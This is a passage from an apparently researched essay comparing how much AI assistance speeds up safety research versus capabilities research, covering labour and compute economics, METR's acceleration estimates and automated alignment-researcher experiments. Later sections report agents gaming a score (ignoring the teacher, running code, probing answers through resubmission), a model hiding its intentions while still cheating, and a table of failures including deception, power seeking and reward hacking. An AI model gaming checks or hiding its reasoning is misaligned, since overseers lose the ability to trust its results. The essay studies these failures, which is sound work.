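A labour exponent of 0.5 for capabilities research therefore looks too high. With 0.3, ten times the labour only doubles the output of capabilities research, while four times the compute multiplies it by 2.6. Both boosts then have a larger effect on a labour-limited safety field. If safety's exponent stays at 0.8, the labour boost multiplies the safety work finished by the deadline by about 3.2 instead of 2, and the compute boost halves it.

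The figure of 0.3 is uncertain for two reasons. First, spending shares equal exponents only if companies choose their inputs well, and a company that doubles in size every year may be unable to get enough chips or engineers at any price. Second, compute spending now includes some labour. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The chips that run these agents belong under L in the production function, but accountants record them as compute. As agents use a larger share of compute, the spending figures will increasingly understate the labour share.

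### What safety projects need

No comparable accounts exist for safety research. Cunningham and colleagues list what outsiders know about AI companies' inputs, but the list does not separate safety experiments from others. They ask companies to publish how they divide experiment compute between research areas, which would help here. Until then, one can estimate how much compute typical projects use from the size of the model and the amount of text it processes.

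By a standard rule of thumb, a language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) to read one token, which is usually a little shorter than a word, and about six to train on it. Denain and Wu give a formula that converts operations into dollars. Their mid-range assumptions are that a chip rents for $2 an hour and achieves a fifth of its top speed of about 10^15 operations a second.

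Suppose an interpretability team records what happens inside an open model with 70 billion parameters as it reads 100 million tokens. This takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations, or about 20 hours on one chip, and costs about $40. Training the same model on 100 million tokens to plant a hidden objective, as in the detection experiments described earlier, costs about $120. Even 50 variations would cost around $6,000, far less than a researcher earns in the months it takes to design the study and interpret the results.

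A third team wants to know whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model safer. It cannot start from a finished model that has already learned the material. Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens costs about $18 million, and a fair comparison needs two models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The team can use smaller models, but then, like a capabilities team, it has to work out whether the result will hold for larger ones.

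Evaluations are somewhere in between, and they are getting more expensive as AI agents take on longer tasks. Ten years ago a benchmark was a file of questions that took minutes to run. Now suppose an evaluator runs an agent on 200 tasks, ten times each, and each attempt uses five million tokens at $5 per million. The test would cost $50,000, and the evaluator would have to repeat it for the next model. AISI has built a tool that saves compute by ending tests early.

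The claim that safety research is short of labour fits work on models that others have already trained. The developer pays for the training run, so the safety team pays only to use the model. Capabilities researchers lack this advantage because they are trying to learn how to build a better model than any that exists. Interpretability work on existing models can still need a lot of compute, for example if a team trains large additional networks to decode a model's internal states.

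The claim is weakest for safety methods that have to be part of training, or that only work in very capable models. For several years, for example, extra programmers would have done little for Christiano's early work on debate between models, because it needed larger models. Research on whether long reinforcement learning runs teach models to deceive their graders has the same difficulty if the behaviour appears only late in a large run.

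Safety research can still gain more from extra labour than capabilities research does, even if only part of it is labour-intensive. Suppose half of safety output comes from work with a labour share of 0.8 and half from work with a share of 0.3, the same as for capabilities. Ten times the labour then multiplies total safety output by about 4.2 and capabilities output by 2. Four times the compute multiplies safety output by 2 and capabilities output by 2.6. As in the first example, extra labour favours safety and extra compute favours capabilities. But most of the growth from labour is in the labour-intensive half of safety research. If only methods from the compute-intensive half can make the next generation of systems safe, the total overstates the progress that matters.

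Some projects are held back by lack of access to models rather than by labour or compute. Recording the internal states of a company's best model may cost a few hundred dollars, but a researcher outside the company cannot do it without permission. A production function with only labour and compute as inputs omits this constraint. Ten times the labour would produce more studies of open models but none of the closed one.

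### What happens when compute gets cheaper

Cheaper compute could help small safety groups by putting larger experiments within their budgets, but it also lets the biggest companies expand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the cost of compute as plummeting while usage grows even faster, so total spending keeps rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after Jevons's observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 describes the same behaviour, since a 1% fall in the relative price of compute went together with about 2.6% more compute per employee.

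Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold, from the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million by then. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, with Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute probably still goes to other users, but the two companies' share appears to be growing.

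Larger final training runs directly use only a small part of any added compute. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between customers and research in 2025, and if final runs took a tenth of the research half, as they did in 2024, they used about 5% of the total. The indirect effect is larger. If experiments have to grow along with the frontier, a company whose research compute and largest training run both quadruple can run no more frontier experiments than before. Its researchers are not much more productive, but its next model is trained with four times as much compute, and this alone may bring a dangerous capability closer. In the break-even condition, cheaper compute can therefore raise c without any research.

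Suppose the price of compute falls by a third, so the same budget buys 1.5 times as much. The output of a small safety group with a labour share of 0.8 rises by about 8%, while that of a group that trains its own models and has a labour share of 0.3 rises by about 33%. A company that triples its compute spending over the same period has 4.5 times as much compute. The small group can do more than before, but the models it can afford to train are further from the frontier.

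Compute matters less for groups that only study finished models. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI reported that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A group with a few thousand dollars of equipment can therefore work on systems about as capable as last year's best. Developers pay most of the cost by training the models, and the group benefits as long as they keep releasing them. A year's delay is acceptable for many interpretability questions but too long for an evaluation that has to find a dangerous ability before release.

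Cheaper compute also makes AI labour cheaper, and this could change who gains from it. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over one year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could run almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. A safety team that has little use for more experiments can spend its savings on agents instead. If its labour share is 0.8, it produces three times as much when four times the compute becomes four times the labour, but 1.3 times as much when it spends everything on experiments.

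In the extreme case, agents do all the labour in both kinds of research. If the price of compute then falls to a quarter, the same budget buys four times as much labour and compute, and both kinds of research go four times as fast, whatever their labour shares. Cheaper compute would no longer favour capabilities research through the production function, but it would still let companies train larger models, so the time left before the deadline could shrink by more than a factor of four.

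## How much AI assistance speeds up each kind of research today

The production function gives the effect of multiplying labour by ten in safety and capabilities research, but AI assistants may not add the same amount of labour to both. Most measurements so far are of capabilities research.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Donations fund its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on training compute, staff numbers and the benchmark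 scores of unreleased models. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The published part of their case rests on an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI designed the index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the benchmarks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted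 the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

Anthropic had a rather slow period before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived and otherwise the same pace as before. But the unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible.

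METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff as a whole did not agree on AI's share.

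Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's, though. In August, the company said publicly that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two, but Brinsa reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

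None of this measures safety research. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

In September 2026, OpenAI said that agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did (Kahn, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, 2026). By November, agents were finishing 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026). These figures measure activity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than writing code and running experiments (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

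### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Labour is only one input to capabilities progress, so doubling the pace through labour alone takes much more than twice the labour. The usual measure of AI's contribution is the labour uplift, the factor by which researchers would have to speed up to get as much done without AI. A labour uplift of ten means they would have to read, think, write code and hold meetings ten times as fast. Such a speedup advances research more than hiring nine colleagues for each researcher would, because larger teams duplicate some work.

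Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated the labour uplift behind METR's figure. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve at more than twice their old rate for the total to go twice as fast. Suppose algorithms used to account for two thirds of progress and training compute for one third. The required speedup of algorithmic progress, g, then satisfies

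(2/3) × g + 1/3 = 2,

so g is 2.5. If each used to account for half, g is 3. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally for finding better algorithms (a labour share of 0.5). The labour uplift is then the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, so speedups of 2x and 3x imply labour uplifts of 4x and 9x.

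Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further gain takes more work. Companies used to keep progress at its old pace by hiring more people. Staff numbers are still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to provide a growing uplift to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the labour uplift may be around 10 after several months of faster progress, though she calls this very uncertain.

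The answer depends heavily on how much capabilities progress has sped up. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the first two steps give a labour uplift of about 1.9. If progress is three times as fast, they give about 12.

The labour share matters as much. AI companies' spending suggests a share of 0.3, at which speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2 to 3 would take 10 to 39 times the labour, even before the easy ideas run out. If labour is also a poor substitute for compute, more labour alone may not explain the doubling. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of labour can make algorithmic progress more than twice as fast. So if METR's estimate is about right, either labour matters more than companies' spending suggests or AI also helps researchers get more out of their compute.

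Earlier estimates of the labour uplift at Anthropic were much lower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI sped up nothing else, output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI code may be wordier and people now write code that is barely worth having. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a best guess of about 1.55. The title refers to a survey in which Anthropic employees reported an uplift of about four.

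| Source | Period in 2026 | Labour uplift at Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Spring | about 1.55 | Informed guess |
| Anthropic staff | March | 4 | Median self-report |
| Kwa | Second quarter | about 2.5 | Amount of code merged |
| Cotra | November | about 10 | Pace of capabilities progress |
| Anthropic staff | October | 12 | Informal polls |

Models improved between spring and autumn, so some of the increase is probably real. Cotra notes that her estimate agrees surprisingly well with the staff figure of 12. The agreement is weak support, because the staff figure comes from Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

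### Choosing better experiments

AI can help researchers get more out of compute by choosing experiments that waste less of it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended research problems representative of work at frontier companies. The model being tested designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, to separate the choice of experiments from coding skill. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of real time, whichever came first.

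Sherburn compared 20 models with the best human attempt at each problem, from a pool of 24 experts. A model that reached the expert's score with half the experiment compute counted as twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as theirs. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores have kept doubling about every 15 months. The recent models may have improved mainly at reaching a good result with less compute.

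This result makes Cotra's labour uplift harder to apply to safety. Suppose algorithmic progress goes 2.5 times as fast. With a labour share of 0.5, labour would have to increase 6.25-fold to explain the speedup on its own. If AI also makes each hour of experiment compute 2.3 times as productive, a 2.7-fold increase in labour is enough. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, since Opus 5.5 was available for only part of the year and people still make many of the choices. Safety research that depends mostly on labour would then gain less than Cotra's estimate suggests, because part of AI's contribution to capabilities comes from saving experiment compute, which such research uses little of.

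AI may also be worse at judging safety research than at designing experiments for a fixed problem. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers scored safety research proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, drawn from the scores in which the researchers had strong confidence, and a model has to pick the proposal they preferred in each pair. *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

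*TASTE* and *TasteVal* test different skills, so the gap between their results does not show that AI is better at capabilities research than at safety research. Choosing a worthwhile project may be hard for models in either field. A closer comparison is the experiment Chan and colleagues cite, in which predictions about which research idea would do better were checked against benchmark results. *TASTE* instead scores models on whether they agree with the researchers, so a model that disagrees gets no credit even if its choice would have led to better research.

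### What safety researchers report

METR has measured how much time AI saves its own technical staff, whose work on evaluations is a form of safety research. It used transcripts of 5,305 sessions that seven people had with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model read a compressed version of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output without AI. METR then divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, which it calculated by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message.

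The result ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across staff members. The person with the highest result ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

The study treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the labour uplift, partly because the language model usually gave longer time estimates than people did. Staff also used AI for things they would not otherwise have done. One person reviewed eight finished pieces of work and judged that about three and a half, representing 47% of the estimated time, would not have existed without AI. The study also covers only time spent with the agent. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets through two and a half times as much work that day.

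These sessions also provide little evidence about the work that is specific to safety research. A METR engineer who builds software for running tests does much the same work as an engineer who builds software for training models, so an assistant would probably help both about equally.

An interpretability researcher gives a more specific account in *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*. The researcher's team was working on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a neural network's parameters into parts that people can understand. Much of the work consisted of training toy models with many different settings, looking at the results, adjusting the method and starting again. The researcher thought that many AI agents could run most of these rounds, and that 6–12 months of improvements to tools could make the work three to five times as fast even if AI models stopped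 improving.

Two months later, the researcher lowered the estimate to between 1.5 and 2. The team had moved from toy models to real ones on the same project. Training runs now took more than three hours instead of less than one, and the results were harder to interpret, so the team spent more of its time thinking about which variant to try. The researcher thought the first post had generalised too far from one stretch of work, but still expected AI to speed up safety research more than they had once believed.

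This is one person's forecast, but it shows that the gain can vary a lot within a single project. Measuring safety research on small, tidy problems can also overstate the gain, since a test on the toy models would have given a figure about twice as high as the one for the real models.

The largest detailed survey of AI assistance, which METR ran between February and April 2026, does not compare safety with capabilities research. It asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students, how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

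METR's own staff, the only identifiable group of safety researchers in the published results, gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey. METR's earlier research found that people overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR thinks its employees' knowledge of this is a likelier explanation for their low answers than safety research gaining less from AI. Different tasks could also explain the low answers.

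The company figures do not separate safety research from capabilities research. Anthropic's estimates of 4 and 12 are for its staff as a whole, and OpenAI's figures on tasks and days of work are for its researchers as a group.

### Why self-reports mislead

METR's scepticism about such figures dates from a randomised trial it ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

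That slowdown was found with the tools of early 2025, but people could easily misjudge AI's effect on their speed again. Developers saw how long a task took with AI but had to imagine how long it would have taken without it.

Another problem is that people can save a lot of time on work that has little value. Suppose a researcher spends an hour with an agent building a dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand, then does seven hours of ordinary work at the usual speed. That is 17 hours' worth of tasks in eight hours, a speedup of 2.1. But if the dashboard is worth no more than an hour of ordinary work, the day's output is no more valuable than before. Respondents to METR's survey reported a median speedup of 3, well above their answers about value.

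Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked at seven respondents who had reported an uplift of at least ten on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were also small, with fewer than 20 people in each. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

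A new trial would avoid relying on people's impressions, but trials have become difficult to run. METR (2026) started a second one in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR believes the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it. Time measurements were also unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

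METR therefore decided to change the design. One option is a shorter, more intensive experiment with higher pay, so that fewer people drop out. Another is to give everyone fixed tasks, so that they can't leave out the tasks where AI helps most.

### If ten times the labour only doubles the pace

Cotra's estimate would be good for safety if the same uplift applied to safety research. If the time left is halved, safety researchers must double their yearly output to finish the same amount of work. With a labour share of 0.8, ten times the labour would multiply their output by 6.3, so they would finish about 3.2 times as much safety work before a given level of capability as without AI assistance.

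Much of safety's advantage comes from capabilities progress depending on inputs other than labour. When the labour share is 0.5, a tenfold labour uplift makes algorithmic progress only about three times as fast, and it does not speed up growth in training compute. Safety research can progress without larger and larger final training runs, so it is not held back by that growth staying the same. Ideas may also get harder to find in safety research, which would reduce the gain, but nobody has measured whether this happens faster or more slowly than in capabilities research.

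The tenfold figure describes Anthropic as a whole, however, and most of the evidence behind it concerns capabilities. The smallest labour uplift with which safety breaks even depends on its labour share:

| Labour share of safety research | Labour uplift needed to double output |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 10 |

AI assistance can therefore increase the total work that labour-intensive safety research finishes in the time left, even if it helps safety researchers much less than capabilities researchers. If safety researchers' labour uplift is only 2, though, their output rises by a factor of 1.7 and they finish about 13% less work in the time left. Safety research that needs as much compute as capabilities research must get the full tenfold uplift to finish as much work as it would have without AI assistance.

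Whether a safety team reaches an uplift of 2.4 depends partly on how much of their time its members spent coding before they had AI assistance. In Kwa's calculation, where code output rises eightfold and nothing else speeds up, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding gets an uplift of 2.8, and one who spent 30% of the day coding gets 1.9. Reaching 2.4 requires about 42%. Evaluators who build a lot of software probably spent more than that. People who work mainly on theory spent less, so they fall short of 2.4 unless AI also helps with the thinking.

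The published estimates for safety researchers mostly fall on either side of 2.4, but comparing them with Cotra's 10 doesn't show that safety lags behind. METR's transcripts and survey predate the models that Anthropic's staff were using in October. In the spring, Redwood Research's guess for Anthropic was 1.55, no higher than what technical workers in general reported in the survey. A fair comparison would measure safety and capabilities researchers using the same models at the same time.

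The other side of the calculation is also somewhat uncertain, because METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and progress on longer and less clearly defined work may be slower. If the dangerous capability depends on such work, the time left shrinks by less than half and the uplift needed for safety is smaller.

### How to compare the two directly

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote in a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that it was unclear whether productivity gains differed between safety teams and others. Three of the 14 metrics they proposed could help answer this.

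The easiest data to collect are on how well AI systems perform research tasks. If companies test each new model on both safety and capabilities tasks, they can see where performance improves faster. Most existing tests involve software engineering, so Chan and colleagues ask for more tasks in areas such as interpretability and red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a system fail. The safety and capabilities tasks would also have to be similarly difficult, since rapid improvement on easy safety tasks would be weak evidence of improvement on hard ones. One way to match them is to record how long human experts take on each.

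Such tests measure AI working alone, whereas most research still combines people and AI. Chan and colleagues also propose trials that give the same tasks to people using AI, people working without it, and AI alone. Companies would decide beforehand how people and AI may work together, for example whether a person can take over when the agent gets stuck. These trials need skilled participants and cost much more than a benchmark. They could use METR's idea of short sessions with fixed tasks, and give each participant both safety and capabilities tasks so that differences in skill between the two fields' researchers affect the comparison less.

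The third proposal is to survey staff regularly and report the answers by team, such as safety and pretraining. If both teams exaggerate by about the same factor, the exaggeration cancels out when they are compared, but not if safety staff know more about METR's trial and lower their estimates accordingly. METR recommends asking about the value of the work instead of its speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers ahead of individual contributors.

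A survey that reported only which team had the larger labour uplift would be incomplete, because the effect on output also depends on the labour share. Suppose a pretraining team had a labour uplift of 10 and a safety team had one of 3. With a labour share of 0.8, the safety team's output would rise by a factor of 2.4, enough to stay ahead of a doubling in the pace of capabilities.

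## Whether progress can be checked

How much a safety team gains from AI depends partly on feedback quality, meaning how easily and reliably the team can tell whether a result is real progress. With good feedback, agents can try many ideas and keep the best, and developers can train a model for the task by rewarding the attempts that worked. Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that even without such training, people who can see whether an AI system does a task well can keep adjusting it until it does.

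A simple calculation gives an idea of how much reliability matters. Suppose an agent tries n ideas and keeps the one with the highest test score. If the scores and the real value of the ideas both follow a bell curve, the idea it keeps is on average

ρ × m(n)

standard deviations better than a typical idea. Here m(n) is how far the best of n ideas tends to lie above the average, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between score and real value, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one.

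| Ideas tried | Gain with a perfect test (ρ = 1) | Gain with a weak test (ρ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.5 |

With the weak test, an agent has to try 10,000 ideas to do as well as it would with ten ideas and a perfect test. If capabilities researchers have better tests than safety researchers, they will gain more from the same number of agents.

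Feedback can also be reliable but slow, and slow checking limits the gain as waiting for experiments does. If people spend half of a safety project's time checking results, agents that do everything else ten times as fast make the project only 1.8 times as fast. It would need to be twice as fast to keep up if the time before a dangerous capability halved.

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) lists easy verification as one of five properties that determine how quickly AI automates a research task. The others are a fast feedback loop, a clear specification, plenty of training data and a small number of fields to combine.

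### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research has a clear measure of success. The standard capabilities example is a language model's error in predicting internet text. Safety researchers also have such measures, for instance how often a model tells users what they want to hear.

In "normal science", people also have to ask whether an experiment was well designed, what its result means and what to try next. These questions are less clear-cut, but new experiments keep testing the answers, and sometimes mathematics helps. Carlsmith thinks this is why physics and biology have such good records. Much capabilities research works the same way. A team whose new training recipe helps a small model has to work out why it helps before using it in a large training run. For safety, Carlsmith cites a study that trained a model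 not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model hid the intentions but kept cheating. The training would have looked successful on a measure that counted only visible bad intentions.

Conceptual research is work that people can check only by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment or proof will settle the matter before they have to decide. Examples include an overall plan for building AGI in capabilities research and, in safety research, a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The category depends on how people can check the work, so it excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, a great conceptual advance that made predictions others could test. Research can also move out of this category. Carlsmith counts the 2018 proposal for debate between models as conceptual work, but better models have since made such ideas easier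 to test.

On this account, safety research as a whole is not necessarily harder to check than capabilities research. Carlsmith considers empirical alignment research about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology, and in some ways easier. Researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, and their experiments run at computer speed, often with less compute than capabilities experiments need. Safety research is at a disadvantage mainly in its conceptual work, because people have a poor record of agreeing on which conceptual work is right.

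Researchers disagree about how much alignment depends on conceptual work. Some think it is nearly all that matters, and others think it is almost irrelevant. Carlsmith expects that safe superintelligence will require a good deal of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems that match the best human experts at alignment research, mainly by doing more of today's empirical work. Those systems could then help with the rest.

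### Nine agents and one score

In an experiment from April 2026, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested what Claude agents can do with a safety problem where a score measures progress. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model labels some data, making many mistakes, and a larger model has to learn the task from those labels. This stands in for the problem people will face when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main version, the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

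The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The teacher's figure is the accuracy of the small model, and the student's is the accuracy of the large model after it has learned from the small model's labels. The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no more accurate than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the errors in the teacher's labels did not lower the student's accuracy.

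Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, sharing findings and code. Each had its own workspace and a slightly different, deliberately vague suggestion of where to start. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 total agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. Without different starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human result.

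Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied on the larger model's knowledge before training, which was much weaker for code. The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system, but it gained only half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out Sonnet 4's knowledge.

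The jump from 0.23 to 0.97 exaggerates the difference between people and agents. The two researchers worked about a seventh as many hours as the agents, assuming eight-hour days, and they only tuned existing methods. The agents could also submit results for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on that test. The mathematics and coding results are a better guide to the value of the agents' ideas. Even so, the agents made large gains on an open safety problem in less than a week.

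The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents could also change a single answer, resubmit, and learn from the change in score which answer was correct. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

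Anthropic chose the task because it has a single objective score, and says that most alignment problems are much less neat. The experiment therefore gives no information about problems where people disagree on what counts as success.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour that already have public benchmarks.

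| Alignment failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
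| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five automated alignment researchers, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers. Training took about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. A method got a total score of zero unless it improved the model's result on every benchmark. The program also rejected methods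 that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Anthropic reported that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For prompt injection, for example, the hidden benchmark had the model use tools as an agent, which the practice benchmarks did not. The trained models also behaved better in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios and tries to draw another into bad behaviour over several turns. The gains held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

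To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and submitted 30 methods covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On deception, the agents' methods closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human methods, though the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

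This comparison also favours the agents. The human researchers never saw how their methods performed and could not revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But a good score lets agents make that many attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour, and 150 half-hour training runs take only 75 hours on one chip.

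Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were about the same. For problems like these, agents may no longer need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start, although people still chose the problems and the benchmarks.

In a last test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 but had missed most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, the best of which closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's result is better than the one Wen and colleagues had at production scale in April. However, the 65% is a Petri score, which is what Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, so there was no separate test of whether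 the model had improved in other ways.

The check on general abilities was also fairly weak. According to the appendix of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed because the check's samples were too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Some of the gain in safety may therefore have come with a loss of usefulness.

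The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning, which a company might well carry out. An agent can try hundreds of ideas only if each test is short. But some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and so rarely that researchers need many runs to see them. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

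### Errors that nobody notices

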